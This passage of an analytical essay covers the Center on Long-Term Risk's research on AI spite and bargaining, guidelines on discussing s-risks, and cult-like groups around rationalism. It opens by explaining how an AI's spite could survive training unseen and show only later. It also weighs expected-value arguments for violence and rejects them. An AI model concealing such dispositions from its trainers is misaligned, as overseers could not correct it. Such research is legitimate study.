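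This is highest when *u* is highest, whatever the value of *s*. A spiteful AI and a selfish one would therefore make the same moves and earn the same rewards, so the training would not remove spite. The difference would appear later, in situations where both sides could gain. Suppose the AI can accept a deal that gives each side 5, or start a fight that leaves it with 4 and the other side with nothing. A selfish AI takes the deal. A spiteful one fights if *s* is above 0.2, because 5 − 5*s* is then less than 4.

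This explains why spite could survive such training, but not whether training would create it. CLR has run experiments on that question but had not published the results by December 2025.

### Bargaining between AIs

In its other main programme, which is more theoretical, CLR is drafting policies that it hopes AI companies will adopt so that their systems use safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals, when they bargain. CLR also studies acausal trade, the kind of bargaining by prediction that Roko's basilisk depended on. It thinks AIs might get this badly wrong, and has written summaries for other researchers of its "overseer's manual" on preventing such mistakes.

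CLR also tries to work out when its own projects could do harm. For example, an attempt to promote safe Pareto improvements might make AIs less likely to use them. CLR has published a memo on what makes a project robust against backfiring, but much of this research remains private, so outsiders who want to judge it face some of the difficulty that Jessica Taylor described at MIRI. CLR's experiments on language models, however, are public, and other laboratories have built on them.

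### Why cooperate with people who want a different future

People who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness have an obvious reason to oppose those who want humanity to fill the galaxy, but CLR's founders and their colleagues argued for cooperation, as Tomasik had. *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons meant to persuade even a determined consequentialist. The hardest to persuade would be someone who thinks that only suffering matters and that the future will be mostly bad.

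Even this pessimist can gain from trade. Suppose supporters of space colonisation could give up 1 unit of what they value to adopt a safeguard against suffering that is worth 10 units to the pessimist. In return, the pessimist could give up 1 unit to do something worth 10 units to the supporters. Each side would gain 9 units, which they would miss out on if they fought.

Vollmer and colleagues thought any attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Hostile acts would also lead other researchers to shut suffering-focused people out of AI alignment, and would drive away donors and recruits.

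A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Count the suffering expected in the future as 1, and suppose that peaceful work would prevent a share *g* of it. A violent act has a probability *p* of preventing all of it, which is absurdly generous, and otherwise causes a backlash that adds *b*. The violent act is better only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*b* > *g*

So *p* must be greater than (*g* + *b*)/(1 + *b*). If peaceful work would prevent 1 per cent of the suffering and a backlash would add 2 per cent, the act would need about a 3 per cent chance of ending all future suffering. No individual has a chance close to that. The same reasoning rules out sabotage, which would also destroy trust once people discovered it.

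The pessimist might also be wrong about ethics. Suppose they are 80 per cent confident in their own view, by which a drastic act would be worth 1, and give the other 20 per cent to a view by which it would be worth −10. Its expected value is:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

Philosophers disagree about whether values from different moral theories can be compared like this. But anyone who doubts their own values has some reason to avoid irreversible acts.

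### Someone who is certain that catastrophe is near

These reasons weaken as a person becomes more certain. If catastrophe will arrive next month and no peaceful action can prevent it, *g* is zero. If no movement will be left to suffer a backlash, *b* seems to be zero too. The required probability then falls to zero, and the calculation no longer rules anything out. No time is left for trade either, and someone with no moral doubts will ignore the last argument.

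A little doubt about the timing restores some of the protection. If the person accepts a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, *g* and *b* are each a tenth of their earlier values, and the act would need about a 0.3 per cent chance of ending all future suffering. That is still far beyond what one person could achieve. Being certain that a catastrophe is coming also doesn't make it certain that an attack would prevent it. An attack could make the outcome worse, for instance by stopping someone else who was about to succeed, so *b* is probably not zero even at the last moment.

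Vollmer and colleagues mention one reason not to betray others that could persuade even someone who expects no future relationship with them. It is based on superrationality, which Oesterheld applied to the whole multiverse. On this view, someone who betrays others should expect similar reasoners elsewhere to do the same. But the argument relies on a disputed theory of choice, and LaSota's use of a related theory shows that people can draw much more violent conclusions from such ideas.

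The document therefore draws a "bright line" against severe violence that nearly everyone considers wrong, and declares that those who commit or advocate it are unwelcome in effective altruism, whatever the merits of their reasoning. In a list of examples by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, robbing a bank at gunpoint to give to charity breaks this rule, but stealing a laptop for the same purpose does not, because it involves no violence. Most people would still consider the theft wrong. Sabotage that endangers nobody would also fall outside the rule, so the case against it rests on the other arguments and on common morality, to which the document also appeals.

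A rule like this can hold however near catastrophe seems, as long as the person accepts it. A strict consequentialist may not.

### What the guidelines asked writers to do

Vollmer and colleagues thought that people were especially likely to do harm if they held three beliefs together: that the future will probably be bad overall, that they should always maximise expected value by their own judgement even when it conflicts with common sense, and that they should take their ideas seriously and pursue them in unconventional ways. The group knew of no actual violence at the time of writing.

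Suppose that an essay has 10,000 readers, and that 20 per cent hold the first belief, 1 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third. If the beliefs are independent, the number of readers who hold all three is:

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 2

Halving any of the percentages would reduce this to one. EAF did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it considered central to effective altruism. It already argued against the second belief but expected some people to hold it anyway, so it decided to promote the first belief less.

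The guidelines covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. They encouraged writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks without saying how the future could be bad overall, and to imagine what their least sophisticated reader might conclude. Under the guidelines, anyone who wanted to discuss the larger question should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting opposing arguments, or could circulate the work privately among researchers. Writers should describe suffering vividly only when essential. Taylor's later account of her psychosis makes this precaution easier to understand. If honesty and cooperation conflicted, writers should choose honesty.

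EAF wanted something in return for its own guidelines, and *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) asked people who write about human survival to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain terrible suffering. It advised them to say openly when an argument assumed that future lives would be good on average, and to mention ways of preventing astronomical suffering where this seemed useful. MIRI, CFAR, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and several philosophers, including Bostrom, endorsed the document. Both sets of guidelines told readers to ask permission before sharing them further.

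### Knutsson's criticism

On 18 July 2019, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, showed both documents to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute. That month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000, a grant that Beckstead and one other person had investigated. In October, Knutsson (2019) published an essay asking whether the money was partly meant to silence pessimistic views.

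He gathered from a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also writes that EAF told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. He understood them to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. He noticed that the guidelines recommended Beckstead's own doctoral thesis, which argues that a long future would be enormously valuable.

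Some of the pressure Knutsson describes concerned his paper on the world destruction argument. After a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. According to Knutsson, Vollmer said he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper online if they had presented it as being about destroying the world. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar on whether extinction might be good overall, though Knutsson does not know what Torges said.

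After publishing, Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. By his account, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant, and Torges would not answer his questions. Torges had earlier defended the arrangement in a message that Knutsson quotes, accepting that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In exchange, he expected suffering to be taken seriously in more widely read texts, and EAF had already commented on material from 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Toby Ord.

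A commenter in the forum thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* thought it very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world, and complained that Knutsson had not given the people he criticised a chance to reply. The complaint is partly fair, because Knutsson had objected to the guidelines privately in July but did not send his questions about the grant until about two weeks after the essay first appeared.

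The two documents confirm much of what Knutsson alleged, including the private coordination and the advice to say less about pessimistic views. They do not show that Open Philanthropy made its grant conditional on them. Knutsson also suspected that Beckstead wanted to suppress views that competed with his own, but this is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's advice that his own side should discuss suffering more. The bargain was still uneven, because Beckstead mostly asked writers to add something, while EAF asked them to leave out a conclusion that some of them believed.

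Moral trade is usually harmless when it involves money or research time, but it is more troubling when it involves what scholars publish, because readers rely on scholars to say what they think. Someone reading an essay on s-risks could not tell whether its author rejected pessimism or had agreed not to mention it. The instruction to put honesty first does not solve this, since writers can leave out a conclusion without lying. EAF could have published the guidelines. Readers would then have known about the omission, and the guidelines would still have discouraged reckless writing.

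The pressure came through grants and careers. Knutsson, who had a university job, asked the institute to remove him from its website, published his paper and criticised his former colleagues in public. That would have been harder for a researcher who hoped for a grant from the same few funders. CLR has kept the subject open, however. Its list of research from 2024 includes "Should we Expect the Future to be Good?", and Torges and Vollmer were both trustees that year.

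## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The five cases range from a deleted blog post to six violent deaths. Yudkowsky banned LessWrong's users from discussing Roko's basilisk, an argument about a future AI that would torture people who had not helped to build it. Staff at Leverage Research spent years examining one another's minds, and the Burning Man camp Black Lotus gave its leader, Brent Dill, great control over its members. Jessica Taylor became psychotic after leaving MIRI and thought her work there was a major cause. Police link the six deaths to the circle around Ziz LaSota. Two small charities, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, study s-risks professionally.

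| Feature | Basilisk ban | Leverage and Black Lotus | MIRI and CFAR | LaSota's circle | S-risk charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-risk or extinction invoked | Both, in Roko's argument | Hardly; Leverage hoped to improve the world, Dill's followers to help a genius | Both | Both | S-risk, as their main purpose |
| Secrecy | Five-year ban on the subject | Leverage's research groups hid work from one another | Much of MIRI's research private from 2017 | LaSota hid ideas she thought harmful | Some research and writing guidelines private |
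| Dependence for housing or work | None | High at Leverage; little reported at Black Lotus | Work, and many friendships | Shared boats and trucks | Work and grants |
| Long sessions on members' psychology | None | Up to ten hours at Leverage; Dill dissected people's motives | Debugging and circling at CFAR | Theories about members' brains; length of sessions unknown | None reported |
| Outside contact | Normal | Faded at Leverage; Dill taught distrust of outsiders | Varied from person to person | Several members cut it off | Regular, with other researchers and funders |
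| Documented harm | Nightmares and lasting worry for a few | Panic and months of terror at Leverage; alleged sexual coercion at Black Lotus | Taylor's psychosis, with disputed causes | Six deaths, with nobody yet convicted of a killing | One scholar's complaint of pressure over his writing |
| Strength of evidence | Good: original posts and a large survey | Fair for Leverage, thin for Black Lotus | Mixed: first-hand accounts that conflict | Strong on the deaths, weak on motives | Good on documents, thin on working life |

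Fear of vast suffering does not reliably predict which of these groups did harm. The charities' staff think about s-risks every day, but the main complaint against their organisations is about what scholars should publish. Leverage did not do AI research, yet some of its staff say they have never fully recovered. People seem to have fared worse where they depended on a group for a home, spent hours analysing one another and lost touch with outsiders.

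Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the worst groups had several at once. MIRI is also an awkward case, since Taylor had friends and conversations outside her job and still became very ill. The charities are so small that a lack of complaints proves little. If one employee in twenty came to serious harm on average, an organisation of twenty would still have about a one-in-three chance of having no such case.

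### Distrust of institutions

Critics say that arguments about AI lead rationalists to distrust ordinary institutions, and that this makes them worse at noticing their own mistakes. Brennan thinks the trouble begins with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, because readers can come away believing that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can solve their own problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Some arrive in the community hoping for a trustworthy authority who will correct their thinking and give them a part in saving the world, but they find ordinary people, whose techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

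Some of the disappointed newcomers keep looking for that authority. This is what Taylor meant when she told Brennan that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities". Yudkowsky has not taken that role, which leaves room for others to take it. According to Brennan, he has kept out of efforts to build the community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation.

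Deference of this kind is usually harmless. Brennan points out that many effective altruists defer to more experienced members of their movement, and that this leads to badly thought-out opinions about charities, not violent crime. Deference becomes dangerous when the trusted person is dishonest or badly mistaken and nobody else can say so.

Leverage is the critics' best evidence, because its staff rejected academic psychology, including its use of control groups. CFAR also developed psychological techniques outside the universities, but Brennan reports that it mostly tried them on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to help. These tests were far less rigorous than controlled trials, but the volunteers could go home afterwards and had no reason to pretend that a technique had worked. The comparison suggests that distrusting experts does less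 damage when a group lets other outsiders tell it that it is wrong.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge, made almost the opposite complaint. They thought a small group with unusual values had too much influence over how people study human extinction. They called this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that technology should produce beings whose lives are better than ours, that we should maximise total well-being in the universe, and that effects on the distant future often matter most.

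Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view may be correct, but they object to letting its supporters decide which dangers matter and what everyone else should risk to avoid them.

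The book edition, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), lists signs of the field's influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General discussed existential risks, British prime minister Boris Johnson referred to the philosopher Toby Ord, and a think tank passes advice from prominent researchers to the British government. On this account, people who worry about extinction have excellent access to powerful institutions, and the danger is that they will bypass the public.

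Cremer and Kemp fear that talk of extinction will trigger what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders use an emergency to seize power and avoid scrutiny. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, with its broad powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. In 2019 Bostrom discussed whether some future inventions would be so dangerous that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent disaster, perhaps through compulsory tags with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp do not think most people who share Bostrom's concerns want a police state, but they compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx.

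This history shows that fear of a catastrophe can weaken democracy, but we can learn little from it about life in a group house. A defender of the field could also reply that people with minority moral views specialise, so there is no need for alarm if those who care about the distant future are common in this field and rare in almost every other. That is a reasonable defence of their research, but a much less reasonable defence of a policy that would put everyone under surveillance.

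Cremer wrote that about twenty people had reviewed the paper, and that some tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They did not know whether the fears about money were justified, and at least one reader replied publicly with an offer to fund serious criticism. Simon Knutsson had described similar pressure over his writing about s-risks. People can suppress criticism this way without any funder asking them to, if enough of them guess that the funder would mind.

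The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize a broader movement, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as overlapping ideologies with shared origins. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence to values that they link to eugenics. They also think members of this movement use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

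In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape the future and think our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. But the label encourages readers to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds all of them, and plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

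Brennan also finds little sign that the people Torres criticises act on their most alarming thought experiments. Torres objects to their raising money, advising governments and learning to talk to journalists, which all social movements do. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole movement is extreme, but a weaker one to the claim that its ideas are dangerous, because Brennan's own investigation describes people who acted on strange theories and hurt others. Brennan partly concedes this in the reply to Torres, noting that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, whereas rationalists act on some of theirs.

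Rationalists have sometimes been right to distrust experts, most clearly about COVID-19 and in their early warnings about AI. Brennan observes that their clearest successes concerned events in the world rather than human nature. This makes sense, because people can soon check a prediction about an epidemic, while almost anything a colleague does can be interpreted to fit a theory about their hidden motives.

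Much of the community now works through the institutions it is said to distrust. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, which only governments could enforce. The Center on Long-Term Risk writes policies that it hopes AI companies will adopt, and Anthropic has tested one of the center's methods. Both organizations have to persuade outsiders who can refuse. The claim that the community distrusts institutions is therefore too broad for the whole community, but it fits Leverage and LaSota's circle quite well. AI safety's growing respectability also does little for someone who has applied for every job in the field, received only rejections, and then meets a group that is willing to take them.

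### How the ideas could help someone to coerce others

The other main criticism is that people can use these arguments to coerce one another. This could happen in at least four ways, some of which don't involve AI.

The best-known way is to argue that the stakes outweigh any personal cost. If a sacrifice costs someone *c* and has a probability *p* of securing something worth *V*, the calculation recommends it whenever:

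*p* > *c* / *V*

In terms of expected value, a person who gives up their life for a cause worth a million lives needs at least a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. If the cause is worth 10^16 lives, Bostrom's conservative figure for human survival, the chance can be as low as one in 10^16. Very large stakes make it easy to demand a sacrifice because nobody has to show that it is at all likely to help.

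S-risks add little to this argument. A person can give up only what they have, and the argument can already justify taking all of it by appealing to the risk of extinction. It doesn't need AI either, since Dill's followers made large sacrifices for the sake of his supposed genius. But the people involved do have to believe that something much bigger than their own interests is at stake.

Fear of s-risks matters more when people judge one another by their effect on the future. If extinction is the worst that can happen, someone's mistakes can at most leave the universe empty. But a well-meaning researcher might do far more harm than that if a flawed AI could fill the universe with suffering. Taylor was terrified that she would cause that harm. One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew LaSota's circle, said that believing every action has great meaning gives people confidence, but also makes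 it easy for them to obsess over whether they are bad people.

The same person thought this belief distorts people's sense of proportion. An argument about washing the dishes can seem as important as the fate of the world, and a gunfight with the police can then seem no more unusual than an argument about the dishes. This might explain some of the violence, but it is one acquaintance's impression and not something a defendant has said. When LaSota's senior acquaintance judged that she would be "net negative", they feared a scandal. Judging people this way requires a belief that the stakes are enormous, and s-risks can make the verdict more frightening, but ordinary worries about reputation can determine the verdict.

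Secrecy protects a leader who is wrong, because nobody else can check the reasons for the leader's requests. It doesn't depend on any belief about AI. Leverage's research groups kept their work from one another, and Cremer and Kemp describe how the threat of nuclear war helped American military and intelligence agencies escape public control. But the belief that some ideas are dangerous gives honest people a reason to keep secrets that harm themselves. LaSota would not tell her friends what was frightening her, in case it frightened them too. Fear of torture by an AI was central to the basilisk ban, while people at MIRI mainly worried that publishing research would help someone build a dangerous AI.

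People can defer to those who seem wiser without holding any belief about AI or thinking the stakes are enormous. As Brennan points out, a newcomer who meets four believers and no critics will think that everyone agrees, even if the belief is nonsense. AI may make deference easier, because most people find technical claims about it harder to check than claims about everyday work such as plumbing. Taylor, for example, came to believe that her boss might secretly know how to build human-level AI, which he denies.

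All four cases affect what people believe they ought to do, but whether people can refuse depends largely on their circumstances. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups inside and outside the community, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation. She thought a major difference was whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. LessWrong's readers could avoid the ban by opening another website, but a foreign employee of Leverage might have had to find a new job, home and visa.

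How members spent their time also seems to have mattered. When Brennan asked interviewees what an ordinary day was like, one who had been in or around the troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant that you intended to let your comrades down. At Benton House, an early rationalist group house where people also believed that the future depended on them, members learned to drive, found programming jobs and played games about estimating probabilities.

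### What ten interviews can show

The evidence for this explanation is useful but thin. Many of the ten people Brennan interviewed belong to Brennan's own social circle. People in the same circle have often discussed such events with one another for years, so ten similar explanations are weaker evidence than ten reached independently.

Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs were central to what went wrong, and they were in a better position to know than an academic who had never met the group. But they also take ideas unusually seriously, so they might be expected to look for the cause in an idea. It may also be less embarrassing to have followed a mistaken theory than to have let a manipulative man take your time and money. The suspicion that they overstate the role of beliefs is hardest to apply to LaSota's circle, because Brennan says its members argued for their theory about threats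 long before anyone was hurt.

The interviewees also disagreed on some points. One described a typical bad group as close friends who share a house, keep the blackout curtains drawn, take drugs and talk endlessly about the implications of some theory. This person did not think LaSota's circle fitted that description, though Brennan was inclined to think it did.

A larger problem is that Brennan gives no rate at which such groups go wrong. The community has produced perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, and the ones Brennan leaves unnamed seem to have done no harm beyond their opinions. Half a dozen is one in ten if rationalists have formed sixty small, close groups, but one in a hundred if they have formed six hundred. We would also need to compare either figure with the rate among similar people, such as young newcomers to an expensive city who share houses and work for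 start-ups, churches or meditation centres. Brennan notes that groups all over the Bay Area have become absorbed in their members' psychology.

Publicity could distort even a careful comparison. Two communities might each contain ten abusive groups, but journalists might write about eight in the first, because its members have theories about demons or decisions, and only two in the second, where the abuse has no philosophy behind it. The first community would then look four times as dangerous. Some harm among rationalists may also remain hidden, since people who depend on the community for friends or grants have reasons to keep quiet. Without better numbers, it is impossible to say whether publicity exaggerates the harm more than silence hides it.

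### The dispute over the word "cult"

People have called the whole community a cult even without a comparison. The religious scholar Greg Epstein told *The New York Times* that, given the billions at stake and the lives transformed by the group's eccentric vision, it did not have to be much more cult-like to deserve the name. Ellen Huet, a journalist at *Bloomberg Businessweek*, was more careful in her criticism, writing that rationalists admire extremes, such as giving the most money or doing the most good for the most important reason. She thought this can give people an attractive clarity about what to do, but can also provide cover for destructive behaviour.

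Epstein's description would fit many technology companies and political movements. Huet's is more useful because it describes how a good aim can become an excuse. It fits Dill's appeals for help closely but fits most ordinary members badly, including the many who have a job, give some money to charity and argue online.

One rationalist answered Epstein on LessWrong by going through all ten warning signs on the first list that Google returned. The writer argued that the community has no central leadership and that nobody has to agree with Yudkowsky. Effective altruists have held a contest with prizes for the best criticism of their own movement. People who leave often call themselves "post-rationalists" and stay friends with those who remain. The writer accepted only one sign, that followers never feel good enough, and admitted to sometimes feeling this way.

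Much of this is convincing, but the writer seems to have misread one of the signs, which is that books or articles document abuses by the leader or group. The writer took this to mean that the group documents how its critics have abused it, and answered that rationalists do not do this. On the natural reading, the accounts by Taylor and former Leverage staff count against the community, or at least against organisations in and around it.

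Some replies were sceptical for a different reason. One commenter said that every Mormon also believes they are not in a cult, so feeling free from the inside proves little. They thought a long technical defence was just what a threatening group might offer. In their view, rationalists would do better to show they were offended by the insult and become less strange in other ways, as the Mormon church did when it gave up polygamy. Another commenter objected that this left the accused with no good answer, and suggested that a real cult would be more likely to attack its accuser than to write an essay.

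Other commenters thought the community was not a cult but had produced several. One suggested that rationalist methods are good at helping people escape cults, so the community attracts former cult members, who then relapse. The commenter gave no figures, but a community can have more troubled groups than average because of who joins it. Brennan similarly says that the promise of the Sequences appeals most to people who badly need their lives to change.

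The two sides in the dispute over the word "cult" are partly talking about different things, the wider community and small groups within it. Thousands of people who argue with each other online can be free to leave at any time even if ten of them living in a shared house are not. The list of warning signs was meant for groups with a leader and a boundary, and Leverage or Black Lotus would have shown more than one of them. The wider community's openness does little to help someone whose group has taught them to avoid that community, so "cult" is more useful as a warning about particular groups than as a judgment on everyone who reads LessWrong.

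### Remedies

Brennan advises individuals to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who are not rationalists. Before believing something because everyone around you does, Brennan suggests checking the argument yourself or asking someone whom nobody in the group introduced to you. Brennan also recommends doing things that can visibly fail, being suspicious of a group whose members spend many tense hours discussing one another's feelings, and being careful about joining any demanding group if you have nowhere else to go. One interviewee's test was whether you regularly leave the house, and the office too if there is one.

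Another piece of advice is to put less trust in an argument the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that you may hurt people or that nothing else matters. Arithmetic supports this. If an argument has ten independent steps, and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Someone could find every step of an argument convincing and still probably be wrong. The rule would also make people more cautious about the case for friendly AI, which many rationalists would consider a drawback. But a person can treat a doubtful argument as reason enough to support research without treating it as reason enough to hurt anyone.

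Ethical injunctions make that refusal explicit. They are rules against doing something, such as murder, even when you have what seems to be a very good argument for it. The reason, as Brennan says of genocide, is that people are far more likely to believe wrongly that it is justified than to face a case where it is. Suppose that of a million people who consider an argument for killing someone, one is in a situation where killing would be right, and a thousand others wrongly convince themselves that they are. Anyone who feels convinced then has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

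This reasoning should appeal even to a strict consequentialist, since following the rule leads to better results than trusting the arguments. It fails with people who think the odds do not apply to them. LaSota believed she was almost uniquely good, so she could have accepted that most people should follow such a rule and made an exception for herself. Injunctions probably work best when people adopt them before they have an argument they want to act on, and when their friends expect them to follow the rule.

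Brennan also advises the wider community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of working on AI safety, and not to treat people as uninteresting if they do something else. When a friend joins a worrying group, Brennan recommends staying in touch and talking about normal things rather than attacking the group. Leverage's staff went to fewer parties partly because other rationalists kept asking them to justify their employer, and this left them more isolated.

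Other proposals concern institutions. Cremer and Kemp want randomly chosen or otherwise representative groups of citizens to debate policies on catastrophic risk before governments adopt them. They cite research suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of cleverer people. Cremer has also called for more independent sources of funding, protection for whistle-blowers and more restraint in labelling ideas as information hazards. Protection for whistle-blowers might have helped a frightened employee in Oakland, though a citizens' assembly could not have.

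In the argument about the word "cult", one LessWrong commenter suggested requiring newcomers to read an account of bad things that have happened in the community. Another replied that an incomplete list would make people feel safer than they were, and that malicious members would try to get their enemies added to it. Both are probably right, and a list that named practices instead of people would avoid some of these problems.

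Brennan does not report a test of any of these remedies, and the cases offer only weak evidence about them. Leverage's staff had watched films about cults, so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough. Its recruiter warned people about panic and depression, but that did not prevent either. Changes in how people live and work look more hopeful. The Leverage team that built a cryptocurrency had to satisfy people outside the building and did better than the groups that studied psychology. One former CFAR employee who grew closer to outside friends while working there had a mostly good experience. But healthier people may find it easier to keep their friends and to choose practical work.

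Some of the advice also conflicts. Staying in touch with people in a troubled group may preserve their last link to anyone who disagrees with them, but a community also has to be able to exclude someone who is hurting others. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events when its staff became worried about her. That may have protected attendees, but it also meant she spent less time with people who might have argued with her. Nobody knows whether keeping her closer would have prevented any of the deaths.
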